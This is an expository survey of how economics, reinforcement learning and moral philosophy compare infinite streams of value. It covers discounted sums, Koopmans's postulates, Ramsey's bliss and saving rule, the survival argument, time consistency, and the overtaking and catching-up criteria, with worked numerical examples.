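# Comparing infinite streams of value: what economics, reinforcement learning and ethics had established about discounting and overtaking

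## The problem of comparing endless streams

Economics, operations research, reinforcement learning and moral philosophy all face the problem of comparing infinite streams of value. Two courses of action produce two endless sequences of numbers, one number per period, and the task is to decide which sequence is better. The obvious way to compare finite sequences is to add up their entries. But the total of an endless sequence is often infinite or undefined, and then adding up cannot separate a good course of action from a bad one. The economist Frank Ramsey encountered this in 1928, in one of the first formal studies of welfare over time. Researchers in the other fields came to it largely independently, and their answers overlap: give later entries less weight, compare running totals, take long-run averages, or discount at a rate that shrinks towards zero.

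### What the numbers stand for

A stream is an infinite sequence of numbers u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, ...). Depending on who is using it, uₜ is the utility or reward at time t or of generation t.

In welfare economics, an entry in a stream usually measures how well a generation lives. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, a reference page on economic theory, assumes that in each period one generation of H people is born and another dies. Everyone has the same utility function, and everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount, so the generation's entry is H times the utility of one person. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, a survey of the economic literature, instead uses a generation's average well-being and assumes that the population never changes size, so the two measures differ only by the constant factor H. Neither measure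 shows how evenly a generation shared its goods, so anyone who cares about inequality among contemporaries has to account for it before writing the stream down.

The same notation works for a single consumer, where uₜ is the utility of what the consumer has in period t. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward, the entries are the rewards. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent chooses an action at each time step and receives an observation and a real-valued reward.

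Whether discounting needs a justification depends on what the stream represents. A consumer who would rather have a pleasure this year than next is expressing a taste, but a planner who counts grandchildren for less than grandparents owes the grandchildren a reason. Whatever the stream represents, time orders its entries, which is an advantage over the case of infinitely many people scattered through space, who have no natural order.

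### Why plain totals fail

Every generation has twice as much value in the stream (2, 2, 2, ...) as in the stream (1, 1, 1, ...). The partial sum of a stream is the total of its first T entries, which is 2T for the first stream and T for the second. Both partial sums grow without limit as T increases, so both streams have infinite totals, and comparing those totals cannot show that the first stream is better.

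A finite change also leaves an infinite total unchanged. If a million is added to the first entry of (1, 1, 1, ...), the total is still infinite. In *Infinite ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) applies this to moral theories that add up value. If the world already holds an infinite amount of good and of bad, and a person can affect only a finite part of it, then it seems that nothing anyone does can change the world's value. He calls this paralysis. Planners face a more practical version of this problem. Ramsey thought that all generations should count equally, yet he used a discount rate in some of his investigations because, as Lauwers explains, maximising the total does not single out one path when many feasible paths have infinite totals.

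Other streams have no total, finite or infinite. The partial sums of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) alternate between 1 and 0 forever, so they have no limit.

An obvious repair is to subtract one stream from the other period by period, then sum the differences. Subtracting (1, 1, 1, ...) from (2, 2, 2, ...) leaves (1, 1, 1, ...), whose sum is infinite but positive, so the method correctly ranks the stream of 2s higher. It also handles a trade-off between two generations. Subtracting (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) from (3, 0, 1, 1, ...) leaves (2, −1, 0, 0, ...), which sums to 1 in favour of the uneven stream. The method works even when the streams never become equal, provided the gap closes fast enough. For example, subtracting (1, 1, 1, ...) from (1½, 1¼, 1⅛, ...) leaves (½, ¼, ⅛, ...), which sums to 1.

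The method needs the series of differences to converge or to diverge to plus or minus infinity, and for many pairs of streams it does neither. HET Website compares (1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ...) with (0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, ...). The differences are 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, −4, ..., and their running totals are 1, −1, 1, −2, 1, −3, .... The first stream is ahead at every odd date and the second at every even date, so neither ever takes a permanent lead. The entries in this example grow without bound, but the same problem arises with bounded streams (those whose entries all lie between two fixed numbers), to which most of the literature restricts itself.

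A more radical repair changes the arithmetic. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (August 2026) described a proposal by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to use hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers in which infinite sums behave more like finite ones. Infinitely many twos then sum to exactly twice as much as infinitely many ones, which resolves the first example. But fixing the value of some hyperreals requires choosing an object called an ultrafilter, and nothing settles the choice. Lauwers describes an ultrafilter as a collection of "decisive" sets of dates, where for any set and its complement, exactly one is decisive. So either the odd dates or the even dates are decisive. If the odd dates are, the first of the two zigzagging streams comes out at least as good as the second, and if the even dates are, the second comes out at least as good as the first. The ranking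 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice in just the cases where subtraction had failed.

### Criteria, and four conditions on them

Much of the literature therefore compares streams directly instead of assigning each one a total. A criterion is a rule that determines when one stream is at least as good as another. It must be reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (whenever u ranks at least as high as v, and v at least as high as w, u also ranks at least as high as w). Two streams are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and u is better than v if u is at least as good as v but v is not at least as good as u.

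A criterion may also leave two streams unranked, with neither at least as good as the other. It is complete if it ranks every pair in the set of streams under consideration. Being unranked is different from being equally good. If streams u and v are equally good, adding a small bonus that improves u makes it better than v, by transitivity. If u and v are unranked, the improved u may still be unranked against v.

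The usual way to judge whether a criterion is reasonable is to write down conditions and check whether it meets them. Four conditions come up constantly, and *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) states all four for bounded streams.

Under *Strong Pareto*, one stream is better than another if it is at least as high at every time and higher at some time. For example, (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). This is common sense for two people but quite demanding for infinitely many, because a gain to just one generation must make the whole stream better.

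*Finite anonymity* is the condition that swapping the entries at two times leaves a stream equally good, so (3, 1, 1, 1, ...) is as good as (1, 3, 1, 1, ...). It expresses Henry Sidgwick's utilitarian view that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Transitivity extends the condition to any finite number of swaps, but not to rearrangements that move infinitely many entries. Much of the disagreement in the field is about which of those rearrangements, if any, should also leave a stream equally good.

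*Stationarity* means that putting the same first entry in front of two streams does not change their ranking. For example, (5, 2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) if and only if (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...). Applied repeatedly, the condition lets a planner ignore any opening stretch that two plans share. It also keeps plans stable. If two policies are identical for the next ten years, someone who prefers one of them now will still prefer what remains of it when the ten years are over.

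*Additivity* means that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison does not change the ranking. If (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...), then adding (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) to both makes (2, 3, 2, 3, ...) better than (1, 2, 1, 2, ...). Subtracting v from both sides shows that u is at least as good as v exactly when u − v is at least as good as a stream of zeros, so only the differences between the streams matter.

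Additivity has moral content, because it requires a rise from 1 to 2 to count exactly as much as a rise from 9 to 10, whoever receives it. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off generation will not accept that. Suppose two plans differ only in the first two generations, who get 0 and 3 under the first plan and 1 and 1 under the second. This person prefers the second plan, where the worst-off generation has 1 instead of 0. Now give the first generation 3 more under both plans. The pairs become (3, 3) and (4, 1), and the same person prefers the first plan. Criteria based on utilitarianism accept additivity or a weaker form of it. Lauwers also describes criteria that give priority to the worst-off, and these also satisfy Strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

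Adding completeness, which is not one of the four conditions, to the first two has serious drawbacks, even though it sounds harmless by comparison.

### The alternating stream

One example shows most of the differences between criteria. Let a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) be the stream in which every odd-numbered generation gets 1 and every even-numbered generation gets 0. Postponing it by one period and giving the first generation some amount c produces (c, a) = (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which Jonsson and Voorneveld call the postponement of a with compensation c. For what c are a and (c, a) equally good?

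For some streams, the four conditions alone are enough to answer the corresponding question. Postponing (1, 1, 1, ...) gives (c, 1, 1, 1, ...), which differs from the original only in its first entry. By Strong Pareto, the two are equally good only if c = 1, so it takes a full unit to make up for the delay. Postponing (3, 0, 0, 0, ...) gives (c, 3, 0, 0, ...). If c = 0, this is the original with its first two entries swapped, so by finite anonymity the two are equally good and nothing is needed to make up for the delay. The alternating stream falls between these cases because its good entries never run out but fill only half the dates.

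Intuitions about it conflict, even for c = 0, where the streams are (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Each stream gives one unit to every successive pair of generations, which suggests that only impatience could make anyone prefer the first. Lauwers says that such a preference between scaled-down versions of these streams reveals a form of impatience. But the first stream's running total is ahead at every odd date and level at every even date, which suggests that the first is better. Finite anonymity does not resolve the conflict, because turning one stream into the other takes infinitely many swaps.

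Subtracting (c, a) from a does not decide which stream is better either. The differences are 1 − c, −1, 1, −1, and so on, so the running totals alternate forever between 1 − c and −c. If c lies strictly between 0 and 1, these totals switch sign at every step.

Under strong Pareto, raising c makes the postponed stream better, so at most one value of c can make it equally as good as a. If a criterion yields such a value, waiting is better for any larger c and worse for any smaller c. If it yields none, the criterion may leave the two streams unranked for a whole range of values of c. This makes c a useful measure of how much a criterion requires in return for one period of delay. Jonsson and Voorneveld cite ten earlier works, published between 1995 and 2010, that discuss versions of the example.

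### A dispute about what was new

On 28 November 2017 Ben West published *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* on the forum LessWrong. The post was about limit-discounted utilitarianism (LDU), a criterion that discounts the differences between two streams and then reduces the discounting towards zero. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2014) had already introduced LDU in a working paper. West was reporting on a later preprint by Adam Jonsson, which implied that LDU can compare any two streams that a decision-maker produces by following a fixed rule in a world with finitely many states and options. West called this "a large step forward". He argued that earlier criteria left obvious pairs of streams unranked, and that nobody had given a good reason to think such pairs would never come up in practice. A commenter, who admitted to not having read the paper, raised a technical objection to discounting and expressed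 surprise at the word "advance", since people had surely considered all this before in economics, machine learning and ethics. West's own survey, *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, had credited economists with getting much further than philosophers. He asked the commenter to elaborate, and whether any other methods could claim to be all that anyone would "practically" need.

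## Discounted sums

On one point the sceptical commenter was right: discounting was an old idea. The economist Paul Samuelson published the standard formula in 1937, and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call it the most widely used model of choice over time. Pick a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of a stream u is

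u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + δ³u₄ + ...

and the stream with the larger discounted sum is better. The weights 1, δ, δ², ... add up to 1/(1 − δ). So if every entry lies between −M and M, the discounted sum lies between −M/(1 − δ) and M/(1 − δ). Every bounded stream therefore has a finite value, and the criterion is complete on bounded streams. With δ = 0.99, (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth 200 and (1, 1, 1, ...) is worth 100.

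The sum is also finite for streams that grow slowly enough, such as the zigzagging pair (1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, ...), which subtraction could not rank. Their discounted sums are 1/(1 − δ²)² and δ(2 − δ²)/(1 − δ²)², so discounting ranks the first stream higher if δ is below about 0.618 and the second higher if δ is above it.

Discounting satisfies three of the four conditions from the previous section. Strong Pareto holds because every weight is positive. Stationarity holds because putting a common first entry in front of two streams multiplies both sums by δ and then adds the same amount to each. Additivity holds because the formula is a weighted sum. Finite anonymity fails because swapping the first two entries of (3, 0, 0, ...) lowers its value from 3 to 2.97 when δ = 0.99. The alternating stream a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − δ²), and the postponed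 stream (c, a) has a discounted sum of c + δ/(1 − δ²). They are equal when c = 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.5025 for δ = 0.99.

### Koopmans's postulates

The convenience of finite answers is a poor reason for counting some generations less than others. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for a better one. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he modelled his approach on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty, which derives expected utility from axioms on preferences over lotteries. Koopmans started from a planner's ranking of endless consumption programmes x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) and looked for conditions under which a discounted sum would represent it. This approach yields both the utility function and the discount factor. He imposed five postulates on W, the function that represents the planner's ranking.

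*Continuity* means that programmes close to each other have nearly the same value. The distance between two programmes is the largest gap at any single date. By that measure, giving every future generation a thousandth of a unit more is a small change, although it helps infinitely many people.

*Sensitivity* means that there are two programmes that differ only in their first entry and have different values.

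*Independence between periods* means that the ranking of two first-period consumptions does not depend on what follows, provided the same continuation follows both. It also means that the ranking of two continuations does not depend on first-period consumption, provided that consumption is the same for both.

*Stationarity* is the condition from the previous section. Lauwers notes that, in Koopmans's later version of the theorem, independence makes it enough to assume stationarity for one particular shared first entry.

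*Existence of best and worst programmes* gives the scale of values a maximum and a minimum. It is the least important of the five. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2009) replaces it with monotonicity, the assumption that raising some entries and lowering none never makes a programme worse.

These postulates do not yet imply a discounted sum. They imply something weaker, a recursive utility function, and the proof that Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, give is short. By independence, the ranking of first-period consumptions is the same whatever follows, so a single function u(x₁) captures everything about the first period that matters. By stationarity, two continuations with equal values are interchangeable after any first period, so only the value of the continuation matters. Hence

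W(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = V(u(x₁), W(x₂, x₃, ...))

for some function V of two numbers, the aggregator. Continuity of W makes u and V continuous too. Sensitivity rules out the trivial case V(u, w) = w, where the present never counts. Long-run average consumption behaves like that, because changing one period never changes the average.

The discounted sum has the aggregator V(u, w) = u + δw, but other aggregators also satisfy the postulates. Becker and Boyd describe one due to Larry Epstein and J. Allan Hynes. Suppose that utilities lie between two positive bounds, and write aₜ for e^(−uₜ), a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the better off generation t is. The value of a programme is then

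−(a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + ...)

so smaller totals inside the brackets are better. This is recursive, with V(u, w) = −e^(−u)(1 − w). In effect the discount factor varies: the better off a generation is, the less weight everything after it receives.

### From recursion to a sum

To derive the discounted sum, Koopmans added a further independence condition, which Asheim and colleagues call Independent Present. If two programmes differ only in their first two periods, their ranking must not depend on the continuation they share. The Epstein–Hynes function violates this. Suppose one programme begins with a-values of 1/4 and 1/2, and another with 1/2 and 1/8. If every later a-value is 1/2, the totals are 0.5 and 0.625, and the first programme is better because it has the lower total. Raising every later a-value to 0.9 changes the totals to 1.5 and 1.125, which makes the second programme better.

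Stationarity extends the new condition from periods 1 and 2 to periods 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, the value of a programme must be a sum with one term per period. Stationarity also requires the ranking to stay the same when everything is moved back a period. This holds only if each period's term is the previous period's function multiplied by δ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

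So far δ could be any positive number, but continuity and sensitivity require it to be below 1. Suppose δ is 1 or more, and that one programme gives the first generation a bonus while another gives every later generation an extra ε. However small ε is, enough later generations will together gain more than the bonus, so the second programme is better. As ε shrinks to zero, continuity implies that a programme with no extras for anyone is at least as good as the one with the bonus, so the bonus is worth nothing. The same argument works for any bonus, so the first period never matters, which contradicts sensitivity.

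The argument depends on counting a tiny gain for everyone, forever, as a small change. This is why Asheim and colleagues deny that continuity is merely a technical assumption.

Bleichrodt and colleagues point out mistakes in Koopmans's own treatment. He never stated which programmes the planner was ranking, and he didn't notice that his axioms imply that utility is bounded. Their repaired version keeps Independent Present and stationarity and adds tail robustness, which essentially requires that a sufficiently remote future have little effect on any comparison with a constant programme. For bounded programmes, monotonicity can replace tail robustness.

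### Impatience

Koopmans presented his paper as an investigation of Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that people prefer to have future satisfactions sooner. Impatience means that if the first of two neighbouring periods is better than the second, swapping them makes the programme worse. The swap lowers the discounted sum by (1 − δ)(u₁ − u₂), which is positive whenever u₁ is larger than u₂. The Epstein–Hynes function also implies impatience. Swapping a₁ and a₂ leaves their product unchanged, so only the first term of the total changes, and it increases.

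For recursive functions in general, Koopmans claimed impatience only for "certain broad classes of programs". Even this was surprising, because none of the postulates mentions a preference for the present, and stationarity can easily be mistaken for treating all dates alike. Stationarity requires the planner to treat the passage from any date to the next in the same way, and a constant rate of impatience does that.

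### The effective horizon

Suppose all utilities lie between −1 and 1. Everything after time T then contributes at most

δ^T + δ^(T+1) + δ^(T+2) + ... = δ^T/(1 − δ)

to the discounted sum, in either direction. For any margin of error there is a date after which the rest of the stream cannot matter by more than that margin. This date is the effective horizon.

With δ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, we need 0.99^T/0.01 ≤ 0.01, or 0.99^T ≤ 0.0001. Taking logarithms gives T ≥ 916.4, so the horizon is 917 periods. If two streams agree for their first 917 entries, their values differ by at most 0.02, whatever the later entries are. With δ = 0.999, the same error gives a horizon of about 11,500 periods. A more patient planner has a longer horizon, but it is finite for any fixed δ < 1.

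This means that a tiny early gain can outweigh a permanent later loss. Consider two streams, again with δ = 0.99:

- In u, the first generation gets 0.01, the next 999 get 0, and everyone afterwards gets −1.
- In v, the first 1,000 generations get 0, and everyone afterwards gets 1.

Since 0.99^1000 is about 0.000043, the generations after generation 1,000 contribute about −0.0043 to the discounted sum of u and 0.0043 to that of v. The totals are therefore about 0.0057 for u and 0.0043 for v. Discounting favours u, even though choosing u over v gives all but finitely many generations the worst possible life instead of the best, in exchange for a gain of a hundredth of a unit to one generation.

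*An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) proposed one axiom against a dictatorial role for the present and another against a dictatorial role for the future. In the version that Asheim and colleagues use for bounded streams, a criterion is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it ranks u above v, there are bounds containing all the entries of both streams, and a date after which replacing the rest of each stream with anything within those bounds never reverses the ranking. Discounting fits this definition. If u beats v by d, and all utilities lie between −1 and 1, replacing both tails after T reduces the lead by at most 4δ^T/(1 − δ), which is less than d once T is large enough.

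The word "dictatorship" can mislead here. The date depends on the pair of streams, so there is no generation after which nobody counts, and under Strong Pareto helping any single generation is an improvement. Discounting rules out a case in which one stream is better for the early generations but the endless remainder reverses the ranking, however late that remainder begins. Chichilnisky's own criteria, as Lauwers describes them, combine a discounted sum with a term that depends only on the stream's behaviour in the limit.

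### The moral case against discounting

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". This view was in the utilitarian tradition of Sidgwick, and the HET Website traces Ramsey's equal weighting of generations to the economist Arthur Pigou.

Ramsey objected only to discounting utility, which he distinguished from discounting money. Someone who can lend at interest will want more than £1 next year in return for £1 now, and an extra pound may be worth less to someone who will be richer by then. Neither of these reasons for discounting money is a reason to care less about next year's happiness.

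In an example from Lauwers, discounting favours a plan that destroys a forest. Under this plan, n generations live poorly, at 0.1 each, while the forest grows. The next n generations fell it at full capacity and get 1 each, and everybody afterwards gets 0. Under the other plan, every generation gets 0.25 and the forest survives. Multiplying discounted sums by 1 − δ makes a constant stream of 0.25 worth 0.25. The felling plan is then worth 0.1 + 0.9q − q², where q = δⁿ, which reaches 0.3025 when q is 0.45. A planner with δ = 0.99 therefore prefers felling when n = 79. A more patient planner, with δ = 0.999, prefers it by about the same margin when n = 798, so the forest lasts longer but still disappears.

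### The case for it

Koopmans shared Ramsey's moral starting point. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he wrote that he would welcome a unit increase in consumption per worker equally in any future decade. But his earlier work had shown that no utility function over all consumption paths combines this neutrality with his other postulates, and he gave up neutrality. Lauwers quotes him as later saying that it was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption when providing it would require a substantial sacrifice from the present.

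Kenneth Arrow's argument, which Lauwers also reports, is about the burden on the present. Suppose the first generation can give up k units so that every later generation gains b. Without discounting, any positive b justifies any finite k, because the gains add up to infinity. With a discount factor δ, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if bδ/(1 − δ) exceeds k, so for δ = 0.99 the first generation need not give up more than 99 times what each later generation gains. Undiscounted rules can also demand large sacrifices when totals are finite. Ramsey's saving rule measures how far enjoyment falls short of a maximum he called bliss, and in his illustration a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it.

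Lauwers replies that Arrow assumes later generations will be at least as well off as earlier ones. If growth gives way to decline, as in the forest, discounting takes from people who are already worse off.

The theorem's force depends on Independent Present, which Asheim and colleagues think is the condition to give up. They suggest that one might reasonably prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, ...), but not (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, ...) to (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...). In the first comparison, the worst-off generation loses and the second worst-off gains. In the second, the generation that gains becomes the best-off. Independent Present requires the same ranking in both cases, because they differ only in the continuation that the two streams share. According to Lauwers, Koopmans himself did not regard independence as realistic and adopted it to make the investigation easier.

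Without Independent Present, some recursive criteria are not dictatorships of the present. In one of these, the aggregator is (1 − δ)u + δw when the present is worse off than the future and w otherwise, so the present counts only when it is worse off. This criterion violates Strong Pareto, because a further gain to a generation that is already better off than all its successors is not an improvement. That seems a real drawback, but the criterion shows that Koopmans's framework without Independent Present does not require discounting.

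The theorem also leaves δ open, and the choice matters a great deal over long periods. Lauwers reproduces calculations by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber of how much a one-dollar investment must return to be better than spending the dollar today. After 200 years, the required return is about $16 at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and $206 at 2.7 per cent. After 1,000 years, it is about $1.1 million and $372 billion at the same two rates.

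### The survival argument

Another argument does supply a value for δ, and it does so without treating anybody's welfare as less important. Suppose the first generation certainly exists, and that each year afterwards there is a constant chance p that humanity dies out. Generation t exists only if humanity has survived t − 1 such risks, which has probability (1 − p)^(t−1). If a generation that never exists contributes 0, the expected undiscounted total is

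u₁ + (1 − p)u₂ + (1 − p)²u₃ + ...

which is the discounted sum with δ = 1 − p. With p = 1 per cent, δ is 0.99 and humanity lasts 100 years on average.

A planner can discount for the risk of extinction and still agree with Ramsey, because every generation that exists counts fully. For the same reason, this argument justifies only as much discounting as the risk itself implies. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent justifies a discount factor of δ = 0.999, and any lower factor needs a different justification.

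This argument depends heavily on the risk being constant. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year for a century and then disappears. The weights fall to about 0.37 and stay there, so the expected total of (1, 1, 1, ...) is infinite and the original problem returns. The risk must also be the same under both plans. If one plan makes extinction less likely, the two plans have different weights, and a single discount factor would leave out the main difference between them. The choice of 0 for generations that never exist then matters too, because it determines whether extra generations at a given level of welfare are a gain or a loss.

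Extinction is also different from the destruction of wealth. Ramsey thought the most serious factor he had neglected was that wars and earthquakes might destroy what people had saved. This risk makes saving less productive, but the survival argument gives no reason to discount the welfare of people who live through the disaster.

### Time consistency

A planner is time consistent if she still wants to carry out her earlier plan when the time comes, provided nothing unexpected has happened. In 1955 Robert Strotz raised the problem of time consistency in the form economists now know, and Becker and Boyd credit him with this sense of the term.

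Suppose someone gives a benefit d years away the weight 1/(1 + d), and must choose between 2 units in ten years and 3 units in eleven. These are worth 2/11, about 0.18, and 3/12, or 0.25, so she plans to wait for the 3. Ten years later the same choice is between 2 now and 3 in a year, worth 2 and 1.5, so she takes the 2. With geometric discounting, where the weight is δᵈ, she compares 2δ¹⁰ with 3δ¹¹ at the start and 2 with 3δ ten years later. Dividing the first pair by δ¹⁰ gives the second, so she never changes her mind.

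This works because the relative weight of two dates a year apart is δ, however far away they are. If weights depend only on the delay, no other pattern has this property. Ramsey argued in 1928 that if people discounted at a higher rate for the first fifty years, his contemporaries would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. Only a constant rate was compatible with his assumption that successive generations have the same system of preferences. As an illustration, he used a rate that halves the value of utility every hundred years, which is about 0.7 per cent a year.

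Stationarity is easy to confuse with time consistency, but it concerns only the rankings that a planner makes at a single date. Asheim and colleagues note that it leads to time consistency only if later planners use the same criterion, counting from their own present. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model. People often violate it, and these violations have encouraged economists to develop hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay. The violations are evidence about how people choose, but they do not show that a planner should choose the same way.

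Time consistency does not favour discounting over equal treatment either. A planner who sets δ equal to 1 is time consistent when comparing two plans that differ in only finitely many years, because those years keep their equal weights as time passes. Recursive functions such as Epstein and Hynes's are also time consistent.

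## Overtaking and catching up

Ramsey found a way to count all generations equally and still work with a finite total. He assumed that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called bliss, and added up how far each moment falls short of it. If a nation reaches bliss, or approaches it fast enough, its total shortfall is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes this total smallest. If a nation stays below bliss by at least some fixed amount forever, its total shortfall is infinite.

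In Ramsey's account, an economy can reach Bliss either because people have everything they could want or because extra capital stops adding to income or leisure, so that enjoyment can rise no further even though people would like more. A nation may also approach Bliss forever without reaching it.

### Ramsey's saving rule

On the way to bliss, a nation has to accumulate each pound of the necessary capital once. Ramsey therefore added up the shortfall pound by pound instead of year by year. At each level of capital, the planner chooses consumption to make

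(bliss − current enjoyment) ÷ (rate of saving)

as small as possible. This ratio is the shortfall that the nation endures for each pound it accumulates. Attanasio (2015), in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, calls the change of variable elegant. It turns one choice about an endless future into a separate small problem for each level of capital.

Ramsey illustrated the trade-off with a family that has £500 a year. He assumed a total utility of 2 from spending £150 a year, 3 from £200 and 4 from £300, with bliss at 8. If the family spends £150 and saves £350, its shortfall from bliss per pound saved is 6/350, or about 0.0171. Spending £200 gives 5/300, about 0.0167, and spending £300 gives 4/200, or 0.02. The ratio is smallest at £200, so the family should spend about that much and save the rest. Saving more would shorten the wait for bliss but make it too unpleasant, and saving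 less would make the wait too long.

In general, the ratio is smallest when

rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = bliss − current enjoyment.

At £200 an extra pound of spending is worth about 1/60, and 300 × 1/60 = 5, which is the family's shortfall.

John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a shorter way to derive the same rule. Suppose a nation saves £z a year and considers spending one pound more. It would then reach every later point on its path 1/z of a year late, so it would lose 1/z of a year of bliss and gain an extra 1/z of a year at its present level of enjoyment. Under the best plan, the marginal utility of the extra pound equals this net loss. Multiplying both by z gives Ramsey's rule.

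Oddly, the rule does not include the rate of interest. The rate affects how quickly the nation gets richer and may affect the level of bliss, but unless it is zero, it does not change how much the nation should save out of a given income.

### Infinite shortfalls and the golden rule

Attanasio notes that Koopmans later called Ramsey's approach an "ingenious mathematical device" for getting around the lack of convergence. But the approach works only if the total shortfall converges, and the economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty objected in 1962 that Ramsey could not take this for granted.

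Ramsey argued that a nation can always approach bliss. If it saves 1/n in year n, its yearly sacrifice shrinks toward zero while its capital grows without limit, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... is infinite. But approaching bliss does not guarantee that the total shortfall from it is finite. Yearly shortfalls of 1, ½, ⅓, ... also shrink toward zero, and their sum is infinite.

In some economies, every plan has an infinite total shortfall. Suppose that the shortfall is 1/ln x at high levels of consumption x, and that a constant rate of interest limits how fast capital can grow. Consumption can then grow at most exponentially, so ln x grows at most in proportion to time t. The shortfall therefore shrinks no faster than 1/t, so its total over all time is infinite, and minimising that total is as useless as maximising total enjoyment was.

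The other awkward assumption is bliss. In his 1965 contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans studied an economy with steady population growth and replaced bliss with the *golden-rule level*, the highest utility an economy can sustain forever. He credited six economists, including Edmund Phelps, Joan Robinson and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, with finding the golden rule independently in the previous few years.

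A simple economy shows why this level exists even if people always want more. Suppose that any amount k saved this year becomes 2√k next year. If the economy saves the same k every year, its annual consumption is 2√k − k, which is 0.75 when k = ¼, 1 when k = 1, and 0.75 when k = 2¼. Beyond k = 1, extra capital takes more to replace than it produces, so the golden-rule level of consumption is 1. A growing population has a similar effect, because the more capital each worker has, the more output it takes to equip new workers to the same standard.

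Unlike bliss, the golden-rule level can be exceeded. With k = 1, the economy above could consume its whole output of 2 for a year, but it would then have nothing left to consume. Because a plan can be above the golden-rule level in some years and below it in others, the running total of its gains and losses may never converge. Comparing such plans requires a rule that does not depend on a final total.

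### Comparing running totals

In 1965 Hiroshi Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, compared running totals directly. The lead of u over v at time T is u's running total up to T minus v's. Under the *overtaking criterion*, u is at least as good as v if, from some time on, the lead is never negative. It is better if the lead is also positive at infinitely many times.

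The *catching-up criterion*, which goes back to David Gale, is slightly more lenient. It counts u as at least as good as v if the lower limit of the lead is at least zero, meaning that for every ε > 0, the lead eventually stays above −ε. The lead can be negative forever, as long as it tends to zero.

Both criteria satisfy all four conditions from the opening section. If u is at least as high as v everywhere and higher somewhere, its lead becomes positive and never falls, so u ranks above v, as Strong Pareto requires. Swapping two entries in a stream creates a lead that returns to zero once both dates have passed, so the two versions rank as equal, which gives finite anonymity. Stationarity holds because putting the same first entry in front of both streams only delays the lead by a period, and additivity holds because adding the same stream to both leaves the lead unchanged.

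Overtaking satisfies finite anonymity and discounting does not, so overtaking is an improvement for anyone who shares Ramsey's moral view. However, the planner gives up completeness and the convenience of a single number for each stream. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that nobody can assign numbers to streams so that a stream that overtakes another always gets the higher number, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

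An incomplete criterion can still identify a best plan, because that plan only has to beat or equal each of its rivals, and the rivals need not be comparable with one another. *Optimal Growth*, an encyclopedia entry, describes overtaking as a partial ranking that still gives a workable definition of optimality. A plan is *optimal* in Gale's sense if it catches up with every other feasible plan.

An optimal plan has to do at least as well as every feasible rival. William Brock proposed a weaker standard in 1970. A plan is *weakly maximal* if no feasible rival ever gets ahead of it and stays ahead by at least some fixed positive margin. If two plans are unranked because they keep overtaking each other, they can both be weakly maximal even though neither is optimal.

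Different authors use these names for different things. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, says that one plan "overtakes" another only if its running total is strictly higher at every date from some time on. Crespo and colleagues also use "overtaking" in this strict sense, but their "catching up" is the overtaking criterion as defined above. They illustrate the difference with the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first stream's lead in running total alternates between 1 and 0, so the first stream is better under their "catching up" but not under their "overtaking", which requires the lead to stay above zero.

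### What overtaking implies about delay

That pair is the alternating stream a and its postponement (0, a). For any stream u and any compensation c, the lead of u over (c, u) has a simple form. By time T, the original has delivered u₁ to u_T, and the postponed stream has delivered c and then u₁ to u_(T−1). Everything cancels except

u_T − c.

For the alternating stream a, the lead of a over (c, a) is the running total from the opening section, which alternates between 1 − c and −c. If c is at most 0, neither number is negative, and a is better. If c is at least 1, neither is positive, and (c, a) is better. If c is strictly between 0 and 1, the lead changes sign every period, so overtaking does not rank the streams. Catching up gives the same results, because the lower limit of the lead is −c for a and c − 1 for (c, a).

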